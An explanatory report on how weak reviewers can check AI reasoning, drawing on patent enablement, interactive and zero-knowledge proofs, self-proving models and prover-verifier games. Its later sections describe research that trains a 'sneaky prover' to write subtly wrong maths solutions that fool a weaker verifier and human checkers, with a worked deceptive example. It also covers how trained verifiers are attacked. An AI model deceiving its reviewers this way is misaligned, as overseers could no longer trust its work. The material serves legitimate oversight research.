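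### Inventions that contain AI

Patent law has had to deal with opaque reasoning because inventors now claim systems built on neural networks, and they often can't explain why a network gives a particular output. In a March 2026 review, the law firm Sterne Kessler points out two further difficulties. A network's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be secret or too large to describe. Also, running the same training code twice on the same data can produce models that perform differently, so a reader who follows the instructions exactly may not get the inventor's model.

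The review compares three decisions by the Patent Office's appeal board. Two of them concern written description, the separate requirement that inventors show they possessed what they claim. In *Ex parte Kirti* (2021), the inventors claimed a machine-learning model that sorted users into groups. The examiner objected that they hadn't given an algorithm. The board disagreed because the inventors had described the training inputs, the training method and the desired outputs, and a skilled person could choose any familiar type of model and train it in a familiar way.

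*Ex parte Allen* (2021) concerned software that compiled a list of a patient's medications and used scores to decide which ones to remove. The application didn't explain how the software calculated the scores or compared them. The inventors wrote only that an expert might choose the weights, or that software might learn them. The board found this insufficient because the scoring was the new part of the invention.

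The third decision, *Ex parte Lev* (2024), was about enablement. The inventors wanted to detect anomalies in data with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitation data while another learns to tell it from real data. The examiner listed 18 items missing from the application, including the layout of the network, the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and any analysis of whether training would stabilize. The inventors replied that such networks were well known and that they only had to explain their new way of handling the data. The board accepted that the field was mature, with more than 10,000 results on Google Scholar, and its practitioners highly skilled. It still upheld the rejection. The application described the task as "extremely complex" and contained no working example.

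In decision T 161/18 (2020), a board of appeal of the European Patent Office held that a skilled person could not carry out an invention because the application said too little about its training data. The invention estimated how much blood the heart pumps, using a neural network to convert a pressure curve measured elsewhere in the body into the pressure in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. The application advised training the network on patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health, but it gave no suitable data set and didn't explain how to recognise one. In its examination guidelines, the office has since asked applicants to describe any features of the training data that the result depends on, though it generally doesn't ask for the data itself.

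These decisions seem reasonable as rules about reproduction. With the 18 missing items, a reader of the *Lev* application could probably have built a similar network and measured how many anomalies it caught without understanding how it worked, much as a doctor could give penicillin without knowing which bacterium it killed. But the reader still couldn't tell whether the network was right to flag a particular transaction as suspicious. Someone reviewing AI work often has to accept or reject a single answer in the same way. Even a complete description of the model wouldn't show whether that answer is right, and running the model again might repeat the same mistake.

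### Depositing what words can't describe

Biologists faced a version of this problem with soil microorganisms that readers could not find again from a description. In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), the patent applicants had deposited a sample of their microorganism in a government culture collection, and the court accepted the deposit as part of the disclosure. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, a deposit in one recognised collection counts in every member country. US rules require the collection to keep the sample for at least thirty years, and for at least five years after the latest request for it. If the sample dies, the depositor normally has to replace it. Once the Patent Office grants the patent, anyone can obtain a sample.

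The US deposit rules cover only biological material, so an inventor can't use them to deposit computer code or model weights (the numbers that a network learns in training), though applicants can already file program listings with a patent. In some respects weights are better suited to a deposit than cells, since they don't die and every copy is identical. Depositing them would also avoid the problem that training twice gives two different models. Patent law already has a similar principle. If a method depends on a particular apparatus that readers can't readily obtain, the USPTO manual requires the inventor to describe the apparatus adequately, and a private AI model is an apparatus of that kind.

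Depositing a model's weights raises serious practical objections. The weights may be worth more than the patent, a powerful model can be dangerous if misused, and many readers couldn't afford the computers to run it. A collection might address some of these objections by letting outsiders query the model without copying it, but this would give them less than a biological deposit does.

How much a deposit would help a reviewer depends on the claim. If a company claims that its model catches 95% of fraudulent payments, outsiders with access to the model can test it on payments of their own, which is a much better check than reading about the company's tests. If the claim is a theorem that the model proved, the reviewer needs the proof, and access to the model adds little.

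A deposit also supports only a limited claim. In the hepatitis case, *In re Wands*, the inventors had deposited one of their cell lines, so any reader could obtain the antibody it made. The Patent Office accepted this. The dispute arose because the inventors had claimed a whole class of antibodies.

### Matching the support to the claim

The part of patent law that transfers best to AI reasoning is the rule that inventors may claim no more than they enable, which a decision from the federal trial court for the District of Delaware repeats from the Federal Circuit. Under this rule, the same evidence can be enough for one claim and far too little for another. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Clarifies That Enablement of Prior Art* explains that a document an examiner cites to show that an invention isn't new has to enable only one version of it, whereas inventors must enable the full scope of their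 claims. Mathematicians make a similar distinction. One Hadamard matrix of order 668 would prove that such a matrix exists, but no finite collection of examples would prove that there is one for every multiple of four.

An AI system might report that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward, and list the first forty values, from 41 to 1,601, as evidence. A reviewer can confirm that all forty are prime. But the claim is false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which equals 41 × 41.

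The reviewer can reject the report without finding a number for which its claim fails. They only need to notice that the report makes a claim about every whole number, tests forty of them and gives no reason why the rest should behave the same way. This makes the breadth rule unusually useful to weaker reviewers, who can often see that support is missing even when they can't find a counterexample.

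The author could respond by claiming only the forty values, but it would be better to find out what they have in common. No value of this formula is divisible by a prime smaller than 41. For example, a whole number n leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and the formula's value then leaves 2, 1 or 2 respectively, never 0. Repeating this check for all twelve primes below 41 takes 197 small calculations. Apart from 1, any number below 1,681 that isn't prime has a prime factor smaller than 41, so every value of the formula below 1,681 must be prime. This covers n from 0 to 39 and explains why the pattern can break at 40, where the value is 1,681.

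The breadth rule helps much less when the author supplies a general argument that contains a mistake. An argument meant to cover every n matches the breadth of a claim about every n, so the reviewer still has to decide whether the argument is valid.

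## What can a mathematical proof system guarantee to a weak verifier?

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a verifier with limited computing power can decide whether a claim is true with help from a far more capable prover who may be lying. For some kinds of claim, the verifier can get a guarantee that holds no matter how capable the prover is.

### Certificates that are quick to check

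Pratt's prime certificates show the simplest arrangement, in which the prover hands over a written proof and the verifier checks every line. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate of this kind that a computer can check quickly. Here "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One question in NP is whether any conference schedule can meet a given list of 200 requirements. Finding a schedule may take a very long search, but the verifier only has to check the proposed schedule against the list.

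A "no" answer is often harder to prove. If no schedule works, the prover has no example to show the verifier, and the obvious proof, a list of every possible schedule and what is wrong with it, would be far too long to read.

In his lecture notes, Paul Beame describes NP as an interaction between an all-powerful prover and a verifier with limited time, in which the prover speaks only once and the verifier follows a fixed procedure. In the 1980s, László Babai and, separately, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff let the verifier make random choices and ask the prover questions. This is called an interactive proof.

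### Questioning the prover

Suppose a prover claims that two networks, each made of 20 dots joined by lines, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. Checking this directly could mean trying about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings. Instead, the verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A lying prover passes one round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds with probability 1/1,024.

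By 1990, theorists had proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position on a very large Hex board. A weak player could become almost certain of the answer by questioning an expert they don't trust. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) tells students that interactive proofs cover any problem they could dream of solving.

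Unlike a written certificate, the transcript of an interactive proof can't convince anyone other than the verifier who took part (Thaler, 2023, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). The answers are convincing only because the prover didn't know the questions in advance, and a third person can't tell whether the two sides arranged the questions beforehand. Every reviewer must therefore question the prover personally or trust someone who did. Cryptographers can turn many interactive proofs into a single message that anyone can check, but the guarantee then holds only against provers who lack the computing power to break the cryptography.

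### Completeness and soundness with error probabilities

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definitions of completeness and soundness, with an allowance for error. In slightly simplified notation, with c for the completeness error and s for the soundness error:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − c when the prover follows the protocol.
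- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − s, whatever the prover does.

The chance of rejecting a true claim, c, and the chance of accepting a false one, s, must add up to less than 1. Otherwise a verifier who ignores the prover and tosses a coin would meet the definition, since both chances would be 1/2. In one round of the network protocol, c is 0 and s is 1/2.

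Completeness requires only that one good prover exists, while soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including one designed with full knowledge of how the verifier works. The probabilities come from the verifier's own random choices, not from a sample of claims, so a soundness error of one in a million applies to every false claim, including the one a liar would pick. A sound verifier doesn't need the penalties and hostile competitors that patent law relies on to expose false statements.

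### Checking a matrix product

In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check for matrix multiplication that shows how much computation randomness can save. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding the results. If each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the product has a million entries, and the ordinary method takes 1,000 multiplications for each, or a billion in all. Other methods use fewer multiplications, but according to Thaler, the theoretically fastest one is not practical.

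Suppose a prover supplies a grid C and claims that it equals A × B. The verifier chooses a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones. They multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the outcome with C multiplied by r. If C is correct, the two lists of 1,000 numbers must agree. Multiplying a grid by a list takes at most a million ordinary multiplications, and each round does this three times, so a round takes at most three million.

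A grid with two rows and two columns is small enough to show every case. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover submits (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier has four possible choices of r:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
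| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

Half the choices expose the error, and for larger grids the proportion is never less than half. To see why, suppose the verifier has chosen every number in r except the one that multiplies the column of a wrong entry in C. Changing this last number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in that entry's row, so at least one of the two values must make the sides disagree and expose the error.

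Each round uses a fresh random list, so the chance of missing an error at least halves every time. After 20 rounds it is at most 1 in 1,048,576. The table below compares this with the alternatives for 1,000 by 1,000 grids, assuming one of the million entries is wrong.

| Method | Multiplications | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the whole product | 1,000,000,000 | none |
| Recompute 60,000 entries chosen at random | 60,000,000 | 94% |
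| Freivalds' check, one round | 3,000,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Freivalds' check, 20 rounds | 60,000,000 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

Spot-checking does badly because it tests one entry at a time, whereas every round of Freivalds' check involves the whole grid. The verifier also doesn't need to know how the prover found the product or what the numbers are for.

The verifier must choose r after the prover has committed to C. In the small example, a prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could have written anything in the second column. The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that a wrong product passes, not the chance that a product that has passed is wrong. A verifier who receives a million wrong products should expect about one to pass.

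### Proofs in which every error spreads

One false line in a long proof is easy to miss. A probabilistically checkable proof is a proof rewritten so that an error anywhere shows up almost everywhere. The rewriting uses polynomials. For example, the numbers 2, 5 and 1 can be treated as the polynomial 2 + 5x + x² and replaced with a table of its values for every x from 0 to 100, each reduced to its remainder after division by 101. If somebody changes the last number from 1 to 2, 100 of the 101 values in the table change, so a verifier who compares the two tables at one random place will almost certainly notice. A real probabilistically checkable proof also lets the verifier test, again at a few random places, that the table comes from such a polynomial and that the encoded steps follow from one another. According to a theorem from the 1990s, any traditional mathematical proof can take this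 form. Thaler compares the verifier to a lazy referee who reads a few words of a paper and can still be highly confident that its proof is valid.

Journal referees can't check proofs this way yet. The prover has to start from a proof with every step spelled out precisely, and the version rewritten for checking is longer and unreadable. The prover must also commit to the whole text before the verifier picks where to look. In practice, engineers use cryptography to hold the prover to that text without requiring the prover to send all of it.

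### Proofs that convince without teaching

After ten rounds of the network protocol, the verifier is nearly certain that the networks differ but has not learned how the prover tells them apart. The verifier picked the network in secret each round and already knew the right answer, so the replies contained no new information. An interactive proof with this property is called zero-knowledge. Formally, the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole conversation without the prover, and could therefore have worked out from the imitation anything they can work out from the real conversation.

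The simple network protocol is zero-knowledge only if the verifier follows the rules. A dishonest verifier could send a third network of unknown origin and learn from the reply which of the two original networks it matches. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson designed a more elaborate version that prevents this. They also found a method that works for mathematical proofs in general. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the example of someone who has proved the Riemann hypothesis. That person could make experts statistically certain that the proof exists without revealing anything about it except an upper limit on its length.

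Researchers at Google designed more efficient quantum circuits for breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. They thought the full result was too dangerous to publish, so in March 2026 they used a zero-knowledge proof instead. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, says the proof was meant to give defenders the information they needed to plan without giving attackers the information they needed to attack. He also says the team did not expect the circuits to stay secret through the year. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other people reproduced and improved the circuits within about two months. The proof gave them no design to copy, though knowing that such circuits existed may have encouraged them to look.

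A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader but would fail the enablement test, because it teaches a skilled reader nothing about how to make the thing. Seymore's imagined penicillin patent is the reverse case, since it enabled readers without convincing them. A standard for AI reasoning that requires only conviction or only enablement therefore won't secure the other.

### Training a model to prove its answers

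These guarantees concern the verifier, and a language model doesn't produce proofs in the right form by default. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained one to do so. Their opening example is a student who gets the answer 42 from a model that scores 90% on algebra tests. The score measures the model's average performance, so the student can't use it to determine whether 42 is right.

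Amit and colleagues define a Self-Proving Model relative to a verifier that people have written by hand and shown to be sound. A model is "β-Self-Proving" if it convinces the verifier of its answer on a proportion β of typical questions. If the verifier's soundness error (its maximum chance of accepting a wrong answer) is s, at least β − s of the model's answers must be correct. The model's success at convincing the verifier holds only on average, but soundness holds for every question and every answer. So when the model fails, the user is very likely to see a rejection rather than accept a wrong answer.

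They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The proof consists of two multipliers, 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A prover who claims that the answer is 1 will fail, even though 1 divides both numbers, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no multipliers can produce 1. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, which means the soundness error is zero.

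The researchers trained a small 6.3-million-parameter model on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Their first method, Transcript Learning, trains the model to imitate proofs that the verifier accepts. In the second, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model writes its own proofs and training reinforces those that pass. The second method can only start once some proofs pass, so the researchers applied it to a model already trained with Transcript Learning. They also tried adding intermediate calculation steps to the training examples.

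| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model got about 988 of every 1,000 answers right but could prove only 603 of them. A user who insisted on proof would have rejected 385 correct answers. Training with intermediate steps removed most of this gap in runs of about 75 minutes each, while the run with verifier feedback took over a month. The models also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than their training examples showed, so they had not simply learned to copy a calculation of fixed length.

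The result is convincing but narrow. Anyone can compute a greatest common divisor without AI, and each new task would need its own verifier and, with the present methods, its own model. Amit and colleagues point out that developers of large language models have widely adopted reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a version of the paper's second method. However, developers often compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with a stored correct one. This may make the model more accurate, but it gives users nothing to check when their question has no stored answer.

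### Training the verifier as well

For most tasks, nobody knows how to write a sound verifier by hand, so some researchers train one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm given only examples of correct reasoning can learn a verifier that never accepts a faulty chain of thought, though it may reject some good ones. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, so the method would be impractical if the candidates were all the possible settings of a large neural network.

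Hammond and Adam-Day train the prover and the verifier together in a game where the verifier tries to reach the right verdict and the prover's aims partly conflict with that. The hope is that the verifier's strategy will be complete and sound once neither side can improve. They began with the simplest version, from Anil and colleagues' *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. That paper had shown that the game's stable outcomes match valid proof systems if the prover never randomises and the verifier is limited in a similar way. Hammond and Adam-Day showed that this no longer holds once those restrictions are lifted. They constructed a problem that has a valid proof system, but where a stable outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for the verifier to be valid. The prover and verifier could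 therefore train until neither can improve, and the verifier could still be fooled.

Even with the restrictions, a single message limits the verifier to checking problems in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day's protocol allows many messages, which in theory extends its reach to everything that interactive proofs cover. It also trains the verifier on its worst case, because a verifier with 99.9% average accuracy may still accept one particular false claim every time, which is all a prover needs to deceive it. The verifier must also commit to its strategy first, so it has to do well against whatever the prover does next. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, with these changes, the stable outcomes are exactly the valid proof systems.

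Their experiments only approximate this theory. In the larger one, a verifier built on GPT-4o-mini judged whether Python programs met a written description, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After training, the verifier was about 11% more accurate with the new protocol than a verifier trained alone. A later change to the training method made the solo verifier much more accurate too, so part of the advantage probably came from the solo verifier's original training. To estimate the worst case, the researchers ran each test ten times and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. This measurement is sensible, but ten attempts by one trained prover are weak evidence about every possible prover. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

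A language model verifier isn't sound just because it questions another model in the format of an interactive proof. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one model question another without any special training. The verdicts were close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, because the verifier lacked enough knowledge of the subjects.

### What the guarantees presuppose

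A proof system needs a precisely stated claim, because soundness is undefined until it is clear which claims are false. The claim in Google's zero-knowledge proof was that Google had a circuit that performs one operation correctly. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, stressed the need to separate this claim from what the proof left open. Google's estimate that a quantum computer could break a key in nine minutes also depends on how fast the hardware runs. Claims about AI models have a similar problem. Researchers can already prove cryptographically that a company ran a certain model on certain test questions and got a certain score. As *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out, most of this work proves that the computation took place, not that the model has the statistical property the test was supposed to measure.

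The verifier also has to carry out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues note that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that does exactly this, which no human reviewer can match. Software can fail too. Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to produce an accepted proof of a better result that it had not achieved (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Running more rounds doesn't protect against this kind of fault. If a checking program has a one-in-a-hundred chance of accepting everything, the chance of accepting a false claim stays at about one in a hundred, however many rounds it runs.

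Finally, someone must be able to produce the proof. Completeness means that a suitable prover exists, but that prover may need far more computing power than it took to find the answer. Thaler recalls that early general-purpose systems would have taken the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations. Methods for ordinary computer programs are now much better, because the prover can record each step and prove that it followed the rules. An AI system may well be right that a drug is promising or a bridge design is unsafe, but nobody has a comparable way to turn that judgement into a proof.

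## Does training a model against a weaker checker make its answers checkable?

Nobody can write a sound verifier by hand for arguments in ordinary prose. Some researchers instead reward a capable model for answers that are right and that a weaker model can recognise as right, hoping that people will also find them easier to check. This method lacks the guarantee of a proof system, so researchers have to test how well it works, and so far they have run only a few small experiments.

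### The first game, in 2021

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* describes a game between two neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the correct answer is "no". A convincing message from the prover helps both networks when the correct answer is "yes", but when it is "no", the prover can gain only by deceiving the verifier. The verifier therefore does best to rely on what it can check for itself.

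In one experiment, the networks looked at small images made of red and blue squares. Each image contained one red or blue plus sign, and the prover always argued that it was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus if it was blue. If the plus was red, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

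Anil and colleagues didn't rely on the verifier's accuracy during training as a measure of success, because a verifier can score well by detecting some habit in the prover's messages that gives away false claims, without checking the claims themselves. So they froze the verifier and kept training the prover to make it accept false claims. They also adjusted the messages directly to make them as persuasive as possible. The verifier from the game resisted nearly all of these attempts. A second verifier, trained with a prover that was always truthful, accepted every false claim, presumably because it had learned to accept the prover's messages without checking them.

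The outcome depends heavily on the order in which the players commit to a strategy. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending uninformative messages, because the verifier would exploit any difference between its true and false claims. If both commit at once, they can get stuck in a situation where the verifier ignores every message and the prover has no reason to send useful ones. If the verifier already knows the question when it chooses its strategy, it can, in the mathematical model, pick the right answer and ignore the prover. Every stable outcome is a complete and sound protocol only when the verifier commits first, before the question arrives. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues still trained both networks side by side, because the verifier-first version required too much computation.

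### A game for worked solutions

Three years later, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to language models and grade-school maths problems. The prover writes a full worked solution, and the verifier, a smaller model, scores how likely it is to be right. A small model is cheaper than a human reviewer, and researchers can vary its size to see how the capability gap affects the result.

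One model plays two kinds of prover, depending on its instructions. The goal in both roles is to write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's should be incorrect. The sneaky prover's instructions switch on a "dishonest mode" and call for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid for the user.

Kirchner and colleagues used problems with known answers, including about 100,000 generated with ChatGPT's help. They split the set in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Training ran in rounds, each with three stages.

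1. The researchers train the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In the opening round, an untrained prover writes them all. In later rounds, some come from the provers of earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning. The model receives one of the two roles at random, writes several solutions to a problem, and earns a reward for each that depends on its role, the verifier's score and whether the answer is right.
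3. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. They then go back to the original models and start again, keeping only the solutions, which go into the next verifier's training data.

The verifier learns by comparing solutions to the same problem. If it gives a right solution the score a and a wrong one the score b, its loss is −log σ(a − b), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) converts the difference between the scores to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 when the right solution scores 2 and the wrong one 0, and about 2.13 when the scores are reversed. A smaller term in the loss, proportional to the square of each score, keeps the scores centred on zero.

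To work out the prover's reward, the researchers take the scores of all its solutions to one problem and subtract their average. A solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above the average earns its adjusted score if it suits the prover's role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. Here is how this would work for four made-up solutions whose scores average 0.5:

| Solution | Score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
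|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| B, wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover earns a higher reward for solution B, which is wrong but fairly convincing, than for solution C, which is right but unconvincing. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way deliberately. They also tried one under which a solution that suited the prover's role always beat one that didn't, and training went worse. They suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style and ignore the mathematics. Anil and colleagues worried about the same "tell". Even with the reward in the table, a very small classifier could separate helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but by the last round it did little better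 than chance.

### What the theorem proves

Kirchner and colleagues use their own definitions of completeness and soundness. Completeness requires the helpful prover to be right on every problem and the verifier to accept every one of its solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution from any prover in the same family of models. This is less than a classical proof system requires, because they want to know whether one can trust a model of a given size, design and training method.

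Their theorem concerns a stable outcome, or equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. It says that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to such an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that:

- a prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem
- every problem has at least one right solution and one wrong one
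- the verifier's loss is zero only when all its verdicts are right
- a solution that suits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't, and among those that suit the role, a more convincing one earns more

Most of the proof is a short argument by contradiction. Suppose that, at an equilibrium, some wrong solution would fool the verifier. The sneaky prover could then increase its reward by submitting that solution, so the outcome wasn't an equilibrium. Similarly, a helpful prover that was wrong on some problem could increase its reward by switching to a correct solution.

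The theorem is a reason to try the game, but it guarantees very little about a trained model. Language models choose their words partly at random and can't represent every possible rule, no known method ensures that training reaches an equilibrium, and the reward in the table violates the last assumption. The proof also puts no limit on the verifier's ability. A verifier that knew every answer would satisfy the theorem without reading the solutions, so the theorem doesn't show whether a weak verifier can judge them correctly.

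### Forty-five seconds per solution

To see what happens without a verifier, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover solely to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different stages of training, allowing 45 seconds for each. Where possible, they used one right and one wrong solution to each problem from each version of the model. In each round, they left out the problems that a model always got right or always got wrong, about a third of the total. No contractor worked for more than four hours or learned whether their verdicts were correct. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and ended up with 15,983 judgements.

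The contractors could reliably tell whether the original model's solutions were correct. Those solutions resembled the human-written mathematics in its training data. After the model was trained only for correctness, the contractors judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems it couldn't reliably solve, where a reviewer is most needed. With the helpful prover from the game, their speed and accuracy improved from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, and it solved considerably more problems than the original.

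This is good evidence that writing for a small model can help a person check the answer. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised at how well legibility carried over from the small model to people. However, these contractors were weaker than the model mainly because they were short of time, since most adults can solve a grade-school problem in a few minutes. Nobody has tested whether the same training helps people judge a proof they could not have found in a year.

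The wrong solutions in this test also came from a prover trained to give correct answers. The only human evidence about deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot study with ten contractors. With a minute per solution, they caught a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's errors, but that share fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed". The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

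If the decline is real, the sneaky prover's errors becoming subtler could explain it. In an early round, the prover answered a question about unsold lemonade with several paragraphs of nonsense about the seller's relatives. In a later round, it had to work out what two flatmates would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, when a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. It wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25, rounded this up to four gallons, and concluded that each flatmate owes $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. Everything else in the solution is correct, and a reader who doesn't redo the division will accept it.

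Kirchner and colleagues think a prover like this could produce practice material for models learning to find errors. But the training still creates a system that is good at writing wrong solutions that look right.

### How weak the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues tried verifiers with very different amounts of training compute.

| Verifier's computing power relative to the prover's | What happened |
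|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced a weak prover with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Training followed the expected pattern |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust, and the prover was accurate but hard to follow |

The smallest verifier gave the prover almost no guidance. In one problem from that run, a father is five times as old as his daughter Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the correct answer is 45. The prover's solution opened with repetitive sentences about introducing useful notation, then began counting in dollars and reached a total of $385.

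The failure with a verifier as large as the prover is more surprising, since a stronger verifier should be harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They also can't rule out that their training settings, which they tuned for a verifier 1/1,000 the size of the prover, didn't suit verifiers of other sizes.

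Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training new sneaky provers against finished verifiers. After the first round, a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's computing power withstood every attack for the full 8,000 training steps. A verifier with 1/1,000 remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the last of the five rounds. Kirchner and colleagues say that these tests are "far from complete". The attackers were all provers trained by trial and error for a limited time, and an attacker who could inspect the verifier's internal workings might do better.

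It isn't clear where a person would fall in the table, because people aren't measured in training compute. But the results suggest that the method depends on the size of the gap between prover and verifier. A developer can replace a small verifier with a larger one, but the people who will eventually read the work stay the same as provers improve.

### Right answers with wrong steps

The verifier in this game learns from labels that mark a solution as right if its last line matches the known answer, even if the steps above it are wrong. The contractors had instructions to judge the solution itself, so in principle those instructions could require them to reject a solution that was labeled right in training.

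In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often right answers and faulty steps occur together. They used computer-generated word problems for which a program can check every step. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that needs the number of glands per manatee but uses the number of manatees per marsh still gets the right figure, and the program catches the invalid step.

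The researchers trained small language models only on valid solutions. On problems like those in training, right answers nearly always came with valid steps. On the hardest test problems, which needed more steps than any in training, the model answered 58% correctly, and 31.6% of those right answers had invalid steps. More than half of the invalid solutions used the wrong quantities but had correct arithmetic and form, as in the manatee example. A hurried reader is likely to miss this kind of error.

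In another test, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions with some of the text scrambled. When 10% was scrambled, the models were about as accurate as before, but none of their solutions passed the check. The written steps apparently helped the models find answers even when the steps didn't hold up as arguments.

None of these models took part in a prover-verifier game, so the 31.6% figure doesn't apply to such games. But the training data for a verifier that learns only from final answers would include some invalid arguments labelled as correct. Training would push the verifier to accept them, which would be most serious for proofs.

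Such labels also require known answers, and people mostly need help reviewing work whose answers nobody knows yet. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to other problems, but they trained on one fairly easy set of problems with rather standard solutions and did not test this. They also doubt that the method suits tasks where people can't put their reasons into words. For example, most people recognise a friend's face at once but would struggle to write an argument that it is the right one.

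### The legibility tax

Training the helpful prover to be clear made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the test problems, while the prover trained only for correctness solved about 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). This difference is called the legibility tax, a term that Kirchner and colleagues took from the AI researcher Jan Leike.

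Some reviewers might accept lower accuracy in exchange for answers they can check. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. The clearer model gets 600 right, and a reviewer who can identify those answers can use all of them. The other model gets 800 right, but a reviewer who can't tell them from the 200 wrong ones has a one-in-five chance of error on each answer. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the difference, and where errors do little harm the 80% model is better.

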